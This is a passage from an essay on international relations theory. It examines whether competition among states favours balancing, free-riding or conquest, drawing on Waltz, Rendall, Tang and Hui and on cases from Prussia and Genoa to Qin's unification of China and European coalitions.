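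Balancing is harder to copy than an army, because a government can hire a Prussian captain and translate his manuals but can't import an alliance. Successful balancing is also often hard to observe, because the attack it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member, and historians still disagree about whether it would have done so without the alliance. A victory like Sedan, by contrast, draws attention to the winner's methods, and the winner is often the state that others need to balance against.

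### Helmets and micro-states

Some of what states copy has little to do with winning wars. The United States gave some of its troops Prussian-style spiked helmets in 1872, and Britain adopted a similar helmet for much of its infantry in 1878. Both countries took roughly three more decades to adopt the general staff. Cadets of Chile's military academy still parade in Prussian helmets every September.

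Sociologists explain this by arguing that governments copy what a proper state is expected to have because it brings them recognition and respect at home and abroad. Wendt cites John Meyer and his colleagues, who found that states rapidly became more alike in the late twentieth century even though their survival did not depend on it. Sharman supports this view with micro-states, very small countries that should have disappeared first if military competition decided which states survive. Tuvalu, which has about ten thousand people and no army, joined the United Nations in 2000. It has a parliament, ministries and a flag like other states, although these could not stop an invasion.

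Micro-states are good evidence that states can become alike without military pressure, but weaker evidence about threatened states. Tuvalu has no army, which suggests that a government can be legitimate without copying everything other states do. If states copy for safety, the most threatened should copy first and concentrate on what is useful in war. If they copy for prestige, the timing should have little to do with threats, and visible features should spread most easily.

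The South American evidence partly supports both explanations. The three states reformed in an order that matches their fears and their means, as Waltz would expect, but the Chilean army that Sater and Herwig describe looks like the result of copying for prestige. Chile may have reformed when it did out of fear, though fashion helped shape the reform. Brazil's choice of models also fits both explanations. It turned to France after the First World War and later to the United States, the two models that *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense* (2016) examines. Each had recently been on the winning side, which makes a model look both useful and prestigious.

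States are still tempted to imitate other militaries. King's College London's *A realistic defence for emerging countries* warns such countries against navies designed for distant oceans and air forces built for prestige, which do little against the threats they face. It recommends that they imitate less and adapt more.

### What the Bolsheviks learned at Genoa

*Socialization and Organized Political Violence* (2013) defines socialization as the process of inducting new members into the norms and rules of a community. Waltz's example, Soviet diplomacy at Genoa in 1922, does involve a new member. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks began publishing the secret treaties of the tsar and his allies. A few months later they refused to pay his debts, and they also abolished the rank of ambassador. By April 1922 Georgy Chicherin was addressing the Genoa conference in polished French and discussing loans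 with capitalist governments.

Other governments had pushed for this change. They withheld recognition and credit, and when Britain signed a trade agreement in March 1921, it made the Soviet government promise to stop hostile propaganda. Lenin could also send a revolutionary who already knew how to behave as a diplomat. Chicherin came from a noble family that included diplomats, and he had worked in the tsar's foreign ministry.

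The change was also partial. The Communist International, founded in Moscow in 1919 to promote revolution abroad, continued its work until 1943. In Wendt's terms, the change was "simple" learning, in which a state finds better means to the same ends, rather than "complex" learning, in which the ends themselves change. Titles took longer to change than manners. The Soviet Union restored the rank of ambassador in 1941 and began calling its commissars ministers in 1946, almost thirty years after the revolution.

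Kai Alderson complained in 2001 that scholars used the word "socialization" without explaining how it happens to a state. He reserved the term for cases in which a state internalizes norms from elsewhere in the international system. This can happen when officials change their beliefs, domestic groups press for the norm, or the norm becomes part of the country's laws and institutions. By that standard, Genoa shows very little socialization, because the Bolsheviks conformed out of self-interest.

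Cameron Thies made a related complaint in 2010. His later work tries to supply what Waltz left out by treating socialization as a negotiation over roles, such as ally, regional power or peacekeeper. A new state claims a role, and established states either accept the claim or push the newcomer towards a different role. Thies thus identifies who socializes states, which Waltz never did, and allows for failure, since a newcomer may refuse the role.

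Wendt's account also raises a difficulty for automatic balancing. He expects the stronger side to do most of the teaching, and quotes Karl Deutsch's description of power as "the ability to afford not to learn". But the strongest state in a system has no reason to teach the others to balance against it. After 1945 the United States helped to write Japan's constitution, stationed troops there and encouraged it to rely on American protection. Japan learned the role of ally, and kept it after the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal.

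## Would selection favour balancing over conquest and free-riding?

Even if states copied successful practices quickly and accurately, they would take up balancing only if it was successful. Waltz tended not to separate the claim that competition rewards effective practices from the claim that balancing is one of them. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Prussia's general staff was effective, but it served conquest as well as defence, so a system that reliably rewarded effective practices might fill up with conquerors. It might also fill up with free-riders, states that benefit from the security others' balancing provides without contributing to it.

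### An alliance of five

Suppose five states face a common threat. Each state that joins an alliance bears a burden of 5 in money, soldiers and risk, and its contribution gives each of the five states, itself included, extra safety worth 3. If all five join, each gains 15 in safety and nets 10 after subtracting its burden. If one stays out, every state gains 12. The four members net 7 each, while the free-rider, which bears no burden, nets 12.

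| Members | Each member nets | Each free-rider nets | Total for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Every state gains from the alliance, but a free-rider gets 5 points more than a member, however many states join. Members therefore die first if the weakest states die, and states that copy their most successful neighbour copy the free-rider. If each point adds a fifth of a percentage point to annual growth, the free-rider grows one percentage point a year faster than the members and doubles its size relative to theirs in about seventy years. Once the last member has left, selection cannot easily restart the alliance, because a state that founds one alone has a net payoff of −2.

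Foresight doesn't help here, since a selfish state that joins gives up 5 and gets back only 3. But suppose each contribution is worth 6 to every state. With all five in the alliance, each nets 25. If one leaves, it gets 24 and the other four drop to 19 each. A government that cares only about its own safety will stay, because it would lose 1 by leaving. Selection among the five still favours leaving, because the state that leaves ends up 5 ahead of the others. A government that worries about its relative position, as Waltz thought most must, might leave too. Rendall notes that successful firms can likewise be expected to give up profits if that hurts their rivals more.

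Japan spent about 1 per cent of its national income on defence for most of the Cold War, while the United States, which protected it, usually spent more than 5. Over the same decades the Japanese economy grew much faster than the American one. Low defence spending was only one reason, and probably not the main one, but the difference in growth fits the example.

Selection can favour members over free-riders if there are several separate alliances. For example, there might be two regions of five states, each with its own threat. Four states join the alliance in the first region, and only one joins in the second. The four members in the first region net 7 each and the one in the second nets −2, an average of 5.2. The free-rider in the first region nets 12 and the four in the second net 3 each, an average of 4.8. Members do worse than free-riders within each region but better overall, because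 most of them are in the region with the strong alliance.

This advantage won't last unless states keep regrouping so that willing allies end up together. Otherwise free-riders keep gaining within each region until neither has much of an alliance left. States can't choose their neighbours, even though they can choose their allies. The great powers have also usually formed a single system with one main threat at a time, so there is rarely a second region whose success could offset the losses in the first.

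### Why arming is different

Internal balancing largely avoids the problem, because most of the benefit goes to the state that arms. Suppose an army costs 5, gives its owner protection worth 8, and gives each neighbour protection worth 1. If four of the five states arm, each of them nets 6 and the unarmed state nets 4. In general, a state that contributes does better than one that doesn't if its contribution benefits itself more than the other state by an amount greater than the cost. That difference is 7 for the army, which exceeds its cost of 5, whereas it was zero for the alliance.

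Geography can change these numbers. Switzerland's army in 1940 protected hardly anyone but the Swiss, whereas the French army of the 1930s also protected Britain, which until early 1939 planned to send only a very small force to the continent. An army can also make neighbours less safe if an aggressor turns from the armed state to an easier target, which further strengthens the case for arming.

Selection can favour states with armies without favouring a balance of power. A state with a tenth of its rival's resources cannot match that rival by arming, so it needs allies, but within an alliance free-riders have an advantage over states that contribute. The strongest state also benefits from an army, which it can use to become stronger.

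### Sweden and Prussia

Rendall starts by asking why, if great powers mainly want security, so many of them gamble on conquest as recklessly as Napoleon, Hitler and Putin did. He answers that Waltz was right to reason from selection but wrong about what it favours.

Rendall thinks survival is easy because states can survive with many different foreign policies, so selection for survival can't do much to favour one of them. Remaining a great power is hard, however, and he takes seriously Waltz's reply that great powers' fortunes rise and fall. He redefines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations, instead of its chance of surviving and reproducing. On this definition, selection among great powers favours whatever increases a state's influence, even if it makes the state less safe.

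The word "expected" prevents a circular argument. A fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one, and likewise a state is not fit just because it once got lucky. Rendall chose influence over power because a state may leave its power unused, as the United States did between the world wars, and because he wanted to include unintended effects. His great powers need not pursue influence consciously. He quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote that a seventh-century Arab warrior would have said he fought because God and the Prophet willed it. A state with such a belief may expand as though influence were its aim.

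Some traits that bring a state influence are material, such as coal. Others are institutional and affect how well the state uses its resources, and still others concern what it wants. Rendall thinks what a state wants matters most for its willingness to take risks. He suggests institutions and strategic culture (a state's settled beliefs about how to deal with other states) make such traits last, as genes do in animals.

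He mainly compares Sweden and Prussia. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition after the seventeenth century and enjoyed what he calls three centuries of relative tranquillity. Prussia gained great influence through repeated wars, and the Germany it created twice sought European hegemony and ended up divided. Sweden is the better model for a government that wants security, and Prussia for one that wants influence. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, plainly did not put security first during the Moroccan crisis of 1911, when he complained that if Germany backed down it could "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

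The comparison is persuasive about the results of each path, but Sweden didn't exactly choose its path. It competed hard, lost its rank through defeat, and became peaceful afterwards. Russia destroyed Sweden's main army at Poltava in 1709 and took its Baltic provinces in 1721. Sweden attacked Russia again in 1741 and 1788 and lost Finland in 1809, and its long peace began only in 1814.

Prussia also came close to ruin. By the end of 1761 Frederick the Great was losing a war against Austria, Russia and France, and he escaped largely because the Russian empress died in January 1762 and her successor admired him. The ruler of Bavaria also took a risk when he claimed part of the Austrian inheritance in the same war in which Frederick seized Silesia. Austrian troops occupied Munich within days of his coronation as Holy Roman Emperor in 1742. A fair estimate of the results of aggression must include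 Bavaria as well as Prussia.

Rendall compares great-power politics to the casino at Monte Carlo, where most gamblers lose but only those who stake a lot ever play at the top tables. The comparison explains well why the players at those tables are gamblers, but it does not show that gambling raises a state's expected influence, which is how he defines fitness.

Suppose twenty states each have 10 units of power. Ten are cautious and keep what they have. The other ten gamble, and two of them win and rise to 40 while eight lose and fall to 2. The gamblers now have 96 units in total and the cautious states have 100, so gambling lost slightly on average. Yet the two strongest states are both gamblers. If they gamble again at the same odds, there is a 64 per cent chance that both fall to 8, below every cautious state. Recklessness can therefore be common among states that have just reached the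 top even if it doesn't help them stay there.

Rendall partly allows for this. He says that a trait can raise influence in the short run and lower it in the long run, as extreme nationalism did for Germany and Japan. It helped both countries mobilise their resources in the 1930s, then led them to take on too many enemies. But if the long run matters most, the same example supports Waltz, because other states combined against the two aggressors and beat them. Rendall's argument is strongest as an explanation of why the system always seems to contain some dangerous great powers.

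### Selection inside states

If great powers behave as though they wanted influence, many should join a successful aggressor and share the gains. Political scientists call this bandwagoning, and Rendall asks why it is not more common.

Rendall finds the answer in a mistake that biologists had already learned to avoid. In the mid-twentieth century, many of them explained self-sacrifice in animals by its benefit to the group. The objection was that selfish animals usually survive and reproduce better than unselfish ones in the same group, so selfishness should spread even if the group suffers. The alliance of five faces the same difficulty, but Rendall applies it one level down, where the group is the state and its members are leaders and citizens. He criticizes Waltz and other neorealists for assuming that whatever makes a state fit will prevail within it, even when it damages the careers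 of those who would have to carry it out.

Waltz argued that leaders of new nuclear states would avoid suicidal risks because they were "hardy political survivors" like Saddam Hussein. Rendall replies that if leaders need risky policies to keep support at home, those who adopt them will be the ones who survive politically. Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, describes a commander in this position. Nicias kept the Athenian army in Sicily in 413 BC partly because he feared an unjust trial if he brought it home, and the Syracusans and their allies destroyed the army.

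Biologists now usually say that selection acts at both levels at once and that their relative importance varies by case. Rendall uses nationalism to show the two levels first in conflict and then in agreement. After the French Revolution, nationalism made states stronger. But it threatened hereditary monarchs, so they kept nationalists out of power for decades. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use national feeling to win support at home. Nationalism then helped both states and politicians, and Rendall thinks this contributed to the two world wars.

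In his view, democracy pushed domestic selection the other way. Most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new, so they reward leaders who resist aggressors over leaders who join them for a share. Citizens also fund wars with their taxes and die in them. Politicians who seek security therefore do better in elections, and as democracy spread, more states began to behave cautiously.

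That creates a new problem, because states that care less about influence should lose ground to those that care more. Rendall answers by comparing them to worker-managed firms. The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg argued that such firms would have to exploit their workers as other firms did or go broke. Researchers have found that these firms are rare mainly because people seldom start them, and that they fail no more often than conventional firms, perhaps because people work better when they share the earnings. Similarly, the Soviet Union put more effort into competing than the Western democracies did, but the democracies were more productive and had far more resources.

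Rendall's argument explains why voters would prefer balancing to bandwagoning, but not why they would prefer it to free-riding. People who want to keep what they have may also want another country to do the fighting. Crowds cheered Neville Chamberlain when he came home from Munich in September 1938, and the US Congress passed neutrality acts between 1935 and 1939. Democracy also doesn't help explain the older coalitions, since the rulers who combined against Louis XIV and Napoleon were mostly monarchs. Rendall says that selection inside states makes all of them seek security to some extent, but losing a province endangers a king much less than it endangers the people who live there.

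### Does conquest make conquest obsolete?

Offensive realists, including Mearsheimer, think a state is safer if it gets as much power as it can. Defensive realists think too much power makes other states combine against it, so a sensible state stops earlier. Shiping Tang (2010), in *Social Evolution of International Politics*, argues that both theories are right, but for different periods. The world was once as offensive realists describe it, and its own evolution turned it into the one defensive realists describe.

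In Tang's account, conquest gradually makes further conquest harder, because conquerors absorb weak neighbours and leave fewer, larger states. Later attempts fail more often and bring heavier losses. Governments that keep trying suffer for it, others learn from their failure, and defensive policies become normal. The publisher's description of Tang's 2013 book dates the change to between 1648 and 1945. The growth in state size could make a large difference, since Charles Tilly's rough count for Europe implies that the average political unit became twenty times larger between 1500 and 1900.

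Tang's argument is weakest in the step from large states to defensive ones. The states that survived centuries of conquest were often the best conquerors. France, Russia and Prussia all grew by absorbing their neighbours, so elimination alone would have left Europe with very aggressive states. They had to change their policies afterwards, and Tang relies on learning to explain that change, but learning is slow and unreliable when wars between great powers are rare. Conquest can also continue until only one state remains, as it did in ancient China.

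Rendall agrees that states have become more defensive but gives a different cause. If Tang is right, autocracies should have become cautious too, because large neighbours and failed conquests also affect them. If Rendall is right, the change should be clearest in democracies, while some autocratic great powers remain expansionist. Rendall would also expect more aggression if democracies became dictatorships, whereas Tang would not, provided that states remained large and governments remembered the losses conquest had caused.

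Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits Rendall's argument better. He thinks the invasion made Russia less safe but increased its influence in the short run. China fits Tang's argument better, since it was an autocracy whose power was growing quickly, yet it fought no major war in the four decades after it invaded Vietnam in 1979. However, China may have been waiting until it was stronger, and two cases are too few to decide between the arguments.

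Rudloff (2013) tested offensive and defensive realism on a larger set of cases, the major powers from 1820 to 2000. He used models from economics to derive how states' behaviour should differ under the two theories. He found little support for either over the whole period, but defensive realism did better when he examined the years before the First World War and after the Second separately. The result for the years after 1945 is consistent with Tang's argument, but the earlier result is harder to reconcile with it. A gradual change should make defensive realism fit steadily better over time, whereas in Rudloff's results it fits before 1914, stops fitting, and then fits again. Rendall's account of nationalism explains the interruption more easily, although he dates the problem from the late nineteenth century, decades before Rudloff's early period ends.

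Other evolutionary arguments favour power-seeking in every period. Johnson and Thayer, in *The evolution of offensive realism*, point out that humans evolved under anarchy for millions of years. They argue that natural selection left people inclined to look after themselves, seek power and fear outsiders, so leaders will behave as offensive realists expect even without an anarchic system of states. They describe a chimpanzee community at Ngogo in Uganda that killed 18 members of neighbouring groups over ten years. It had almost wiped out one rival group by 2009 and expanded its territory by more than 20 per cent.

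The chimpanzee case shows how conquest can benefit attackers when nobody balances against them. The attackers risked little because they came in groups and caught victims alone, and no third community came to the victims' aid. Chimpanzees with more territory are heavier and have more young, so natural selection can spread the behaviour. States don't reproduce this way, so the argument concerns the people who run them. Johnson and Thayer also accept that fear and self-interest can lead to alliances. If so, the same inherited traits could produce conquest in one case and balancing in another, and the theory needs another factor to explain which occurs.

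### Rival ambitions

Waltz had an answer that doesn't require selection to favour balancing. Great powers do not want one of their number to win, so they oppose whichever is ahead, even if each would like to win itself. He compared them with politicians competing for a party's nomination. The politicians at first combine to stop the front-runner, but once somebody looks like winning, nearly all of them join the winner. This is safe for them, because the losers may still get something and are in no danger, whereas a state that helps another to dominate may be at its mercy afterwards.

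In a simple example, one state has 4 units of power, two others have 3 each, and all three want to dominate. If the two weaker states resist together, they have 6 units against 4. If one of them joins the leader, the pair can conquer the third state and divide its 3 units. Unless the junior partner gets at least 2, it will end up weaker than the leader, with nobody left to help it. The leader has little reason to offer that much and could break its promise later. An ambitious weaker state should therefore resist, even though it doesn't want a balance. It can't free-ride either, because the third state has only 3 units and would lose if it fought the leader alone.

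A stronger ally can turn on its junior partner, as France did on Spain in 1808. Spain had been allied with France for most of the time since 1796, and in 1807 it let French troops cross its territory to attack Portugal. Napoleon then used those troops to take over Spain and put his brother on the throne.

Rendall's argument can strengthen this reply. If selection fills the top ranks with ambitious states, a would-be hegemon will face rivals who have their own plans and are unwilling to accept second place. Competition might then favour conquerors and still produce a balance. But selection would explain only the ambition. The balance would depend on governments seeing who was ahead and acting in time, which again requires the foresight that Waltz hoped to do without. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory's greatest virtue is normative, because it explains how the world should work. On that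 view, balancing can be good advice even though states often ignore it.

Mutual blocking also works less well when there are more states. Suppose the leader has 6 units and four others have 3 each. Any three of the four can outweigh the leader, so each would prefer to stay out and leave the balancing to the other three. Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare treat this as compatible with his theory, on the ground that states pass the buck when they can expect others to do the balancing. That expectation can be wrong. In 1939 Stalin counted on a long war between Germany and the Western powers, but France collapsed within six weeks of the German attack in May 1940.

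The warning about becoming the next victim also doesn't always hold. Bandwagoning benefits the weaker state if its stronger partner can't easily turn on it, perhaps because of other rivals, or if the weaker state can change sides in time, as Bavaria did in 1813. It can also benefit the weaker state when the danger is far off. Massinissa, the North African king whom Hume criticised for helping Rome against Carthage, greatly enlarged his kingdom by doing so. Rome annexed most of it only in 46 BC, about 160 years after he had changed sides.

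Ambitious rivals may also agree to expand together. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a share of Poland because none wanted another to gain too much there. Dividing the territory kept any one of them from gaining a large advantage over the others, and by 1795 they had taken the whole country.

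## Does hard competition leave a balance or a single survivor?

After Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland, all three remained, and each could still block the others. But conquest can continue past that point. Each state a conqueror absorbs makes the conqueror stronger and leaves fewer states to combine against it. This is awkward for Waltz, because eliminating states might make balancing common but also removes the states that would have to do it.

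The problem is worst among great powers, because there are so few. By the earlier calculation, a system of six would need about 13 deaths for balancing to spread through most of it, if a newcomer replaced every power that dropped out. Without newcomers, one power would control the whole system after five deaths. More frequent wars would not help, because they would make the deaths happen sooner without raising the limit of five.

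Competition in markets also sometimes leaves one dominant firm. By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly nine-tenths of America's oil, and it still dominated the industry in 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. Under anarchy no court can break up an empire, but Waltz thought that other states would. In 1993 he wrote that hegemony leads to balance, and that it had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

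### The record outside modern Europe

Most of what scholars believed about balances of power came from Europe since about 1500 and the global system that grew out of it. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) used eight case studies from other places and periods to test Waltz's claim. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BC, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, and northern India up to 232 BC. Others cover ancient China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The contributors also wrote a joint article about the project, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*.

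A system counted as balanced if it had two or more leading powers. The editors defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and treated it as a matter of degree, depending on how much of the system a state controlled in this way. If one state dominated most of the system, they classed the system as hierarchic, even if some tribes or distant kingdoms remained outside its control. This definition of hegemony is close to Fazal's definition of state death, except that Fazal requires a formal loss of control. The states around a strong hegemon are therefore dead or nearly dead by her standard.

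The editors counted an alliance as balancing only if it was aimed at the state that might come to dominate the whole system. A king who joined that state to defeat a local enemy was bandwagoning, even if his choice was sensible. The editors also looked for balancing that had failed, because their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again" and judging the theory on outcomes alone would have refuted it at once.

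Assyria ruled most of the Middle East by about 640 BC, but in 612 the Babylonians and the Medes, a people from western Iran, destroyed its capital, Nineveh. Waltz might cite this coalition against a hegemon as evidence of balancing. But the victors did not hold each other in check for long. Cyrus of Persia overthrew the Medes around 550 and took Babylon in 539, and his empire was soon larger than Assyria's had ever been. Kaufman and colleagues point out that efforts to balance an old hegemon can clear the way for a new one.

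Hegemony can also last when other states don't try very hard to end it. The Ming emperors, who ruled China from 1368 to 1644, expected Korea's kings to acknowledge their superiority and send tribute, but mostly let them govern Korea themselves. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming sent an army to help. Korea had little reason to organise a coalition against China, and it was still a separate state when the Ming dynasty fell. A system can therefore have one dominant power without having a single survivor, and Waltz's theory has trouble explaining either outcome.

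The eight cases are not a random sample of history, so they can't show that hegemony is the normal condition of world politics. Empires leave better records than quarrelling small states do, and scholars looking for failures of balancing will naturally turn to Rome and Assyria. The cases still refute the claim that balance is normal everywhere, because a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove a universal claim, and these lasted for centuries.

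*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also concluded that international relations do not naturally tend toward balances. Nexon thought a weak version of the theory might survive. He explained in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that this version would have to separate the processes Waltz described from the balances Waltz expected them to produce. States would still feel pressure to arm and ally, but the result might be an empire. This version is defensible, but it no longer explains balances of power.

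### Qin and the Warring States

In his 1986 reply to critics, Waltz cited ancient China as evidence that states behave in similar ways wherever they compete freely. The competition among the Chinese states ended in 221 BC with one state ruling all the others. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui asks why it ended that way when Europe's did not.

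For about three centuries the Chinese system worked much as Waltz would have predicted. Hui dates the system's beginning to 656 BC, when the eastern state of Qi led an alliance that checked the southern state of Chu. When Qi declined, Jin took over and checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. Wei, one of the three states that Jin had split into, attacked two neighbours in the mid-fourth century and lost to Qi both times.

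Qin, a state in the far west distinct from Qi, was one of the weaker great powers for most of this time. It began reforms in 356 BC. Officials rose by merit instead of noble birth, and a chain of prefectures, counties and villages let the court reach individual households. Every registered man received land, owed heavy taxes on it, and could be conscripted. Soldiers earned land and honours for victory and faced torture or death for desertion. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers from 656 BC until the reforms, and Qin started 11 of them. It started 51 of the 95 that followed.

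| Date (BC) | Qin's rise |
|---|---|
| 293 | Qin destroys the best troops of Han and Wei |
| 284 | An alliance crushes Qi, until then Qin's strongest rival |
| 279 | Qin takes the western half of Chu |
| 260 | Qin defeats Zhao, the last rival able to resist it alone |
| 257 | Qin holds about half the territory in the system |
| 230–221 | Qin conquers Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi, in that order |

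The states threatened by Qin knew about balancing. By the 330s and 320s BC, diplomats were promoting *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states against Qin. Yet Qin's 51 wars of expansion met only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

Alliances against Qin succeeded in three of eight attempts, whereas Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started. The comparison is rough, since states may have been more willing to ally when Qin looked vulnerable, but it suggests that alliances were the best defence available and that states seldom used them. If competition reliably spread whatever worked, alliances should have become more common as the danger grew, but there were no effective ones after 247 BC.

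Hui gives several reasons. The six other states attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were busy. For decades it was also unclear which state was the most dangerous. Qi looked stronger than Qin until about 288, so the alliance that ruined Qi in 284 was reasonable balancing, but it also removed the one state that might have held Qin back.

Qin worked hard to keep its enemies apart. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He agreed, but Qin gave him only six. The furious king attacked Qin twice and lost both times, and Qi did not intervene. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him and the alliance collapsed.

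The states also imitated one another. Qin modelled its reforms largely on those of Wei, and all of its rivals had adopted some of the same measures. But Qin applied them more thoroughly than the states it had copied, so imitation helped a backward state get ahead of them, not just catch up. States also did not always use their reformed armies for balancing. Zhao created an independent cavalry force in 307 BC and used its new strength to conquer Zhongshan, a smaller neighbour, while Qin was growing.

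By the time everybody could see that Qin was the main threat, most of its rivals were too weak to reform again. Qin kept them weak by killing defeated soldiers in large numbers, so they could not rebuild their armies. Hui cites the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that people in trouble have the strongest motive to innovate and the least capacity to do it. Defeat spurred Prussia to reform after 1806 and France after 1871, but both survived with most of their population intact.

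The eliminations came too late to change any state's policy. When Han became the first of the six to fall, in 230 BC, the other five together were already weaker than Qin, so even a ruler who drew the right conclusion from Han's fate could not have done much about it. The crown prince of Yan sent an assassin to kill the king of Qin in 227, but the attempt failed. Qi had kept out of great-power politics since its defeat in 284, and by the time it surrendered in 221 it had nobody left to ally with. Within nine years of Han's fall, Qin had turned a system of seven states into an empire.

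Qin's dynasty collapsed within fifteen years because it overburdened its subjects. The old states briefly reappeared, but a new dynasty, the Han, soon reunited most of the country, using the administration Qin had built. An outside power, the Xiongnu confederation of northern nomads, then became a different kind of counterweight. In 200 BC the Xiongnu surrounded the first Han emperor and his army, and for decades afterwards the Han sent them silk and grain to keep the peace.

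Japan went through something similar in its own age of warring states in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* (The Scholar's Stage) describes how, in both countries, massed infantry replaced small forces of aristocratic cavalry, governments centralised, and the number of states dwindled. Several lords combined against Oda Nobunaga, the most successful conqueror, in the early 1570s. The most dangerous of them, Takeda Shingen, died mid-campaign in 1573, and Nobunaga destroyed two of the others that year. Nobunaga died in 1582 when one of his own generals attacked him. His death did not restore a balance, because another of his generals, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, took over most of his army and finished the conquest in 1590.

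### Why nobody conquered Europe

Europe had at least as many would-be conquerors. The Habsburg emperor Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all alarmed their neighbours and failed. Waltz argues that they failed because their neighbours balanced against them. Hui accepts that the neighbours balanced, but she thinks the early conquerors were also rather ineffective.

The French and Habsburg rulers who fought over Italy from 1494 hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold government offices instead of building an administration that could tax and conscript their subjects directly. Hui calls these methods "self-weakening expedients", because they produced an army quickly but left the state poorer. A buyer of a tax office kept part of the taxes, and a lender might demand years of future revenue as security. Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers in 1575, and the next year his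 unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, one of the richest cities under his rule.

Hui develops the comparison at length in her 2005 book. She traces the difference partly to timing, and later wrote that it mattered whether trade had expanded before or after the states began competing as a system. The early Chinese rulers had to organise their own people because they lacked the bankers and military contractors that European kings could turn to.

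Revolutionary France finally adopted something like Qin's methods, with universal conscription, promotion by merit and direct taxation. By 1810 Napoleon controlled most of the continent. But he depended on allies for about half of the 600,000 men he gathered to invade Russia in 1812, and after the invasion ended in disaster, Prussia and then Austria changed sides. The king of Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu from his own subjects alone, although France probably had more people than all the Warring States combined. Britain's efficient system of public borrowing also allowed it to pay Napoleon's enemies to keep fighting.

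Hui may make too much of the dependence on allies. Rome's Italian allies supplied at least half of its troops during the centuries in which it conquered the Mediterranean, and most of them stayed loyal even after Hannibal had destroyed several Roman armies. Napoleon's allies hurt him because they were large states with their own governments and armies, and could join his enemies. With only two systems to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from taxes and how much from Europe's seas, its religions or luck.

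*Anarchy and empire*, King's College London's outline of a talk by Jason Sharman, argues that divisions between Catholics and Protestants, and later between nations, frustrated conquerors in Europe at least as much as military obstacles did. Successful conquerors elsewhere were "culturally agile" as well as strong. The Manchus, for example, took Beijing in 1644 with a fairly small army, kept the Chinese examinations and bureaucracy, and ruled for more than 250 years. Charles V could hardly have won acceptance from Lutheran princes in the same way while remaining a Catholic emperor.

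On all these accounts, Europe kept its balance partly because conquest was difficult there. If so, the long European record supports Waltz less than its length suggests. The same features of the continent may have helped defeat every failed bid for hegemony, so these failures may not be separate pieces of evidence for balancing.

### Armies and navies

Even in Europe, great powers balanced selectively. Jack Levy and William Thompson examined about five centuries of alliances among great powers. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against a land power approaching hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that were comparably dominant in the wider world.

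At sea, by contrast, Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that as naval and global economic power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller, while alliances with the leader became larger and more frequent. They explain that sea powers usually want access to markets more than their rivals' territory. A navy also can't occupy a great power, although it can blockade one.

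The exceptions include a large one, the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain. But in the century after Napoleon's defeat, when the British navy was far ahead of any other, no comparable coalition formed. Waltz's theory concerns power as such, so it gives no obvious reason to treat a fleet differently from an army. The findings make more sense if governments consider both a state's power and whether it is likely to invade them, which requires them to judge its methods and aims.

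The finding about weaker land powers raises a question of timing. If states react only to a leader that is already close to hegemony, they must still be strong enough to stop it. Suppose the leader has a share L of all the power in the system, and the others can bring a fraction e of their combined strength to bear against it. They outweigh it only if e(1 − L) is greater than L, or in other words if

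L < e/(1 + e)

A coalition that wastes none of its strength (e = 1) can therefore wait until the leader has almost half the power. If distance, mistrust and free-riding waste half of the coalition's strength, it must act before the leader has one-third of the power. Against a leader with 40 per cent, the coalition must use more than two-thirds of its strength.

European states could safely be slow to react, because poor administration and disloyal allies usually kept would-be hegemons below the limit for a long time. Qin's rivals could not, because Qin held half the territory in the system from about 257 BC. If territory is a fair guide to power, Qin had reached the limit, and even a perfect coalition would be no stronger than Qin. The alliance of 247 still won, so the limit is not exact, since generals and luck also matter. But states that were slow to react in 300 BC could still recover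 from their mistake, while fifty years later they had almost no way to do so.

### Systems in which the rules are known

Historians can't rerun the third century BC with one condition changed, so political scientists have built computer simulations of state systems, in which they set the rules and observe the results. An early example was *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977), by Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka, which simulated states on a map of hexagonal territories. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll published their own simulation in 1990, and Lars-Erik Cederman followed later in the decade.

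These models can show whether conquest leads to one empire, but they have limits as tests of Waltz's theory. According to *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, most such work looked only at the size of political units and used few simulation runs. A handful of runs can't establish how often an outcome occurs. A model in which only size changes tracks territory passing from one state to another, but a test of Waltz's theory must also track whether a policy spreads.

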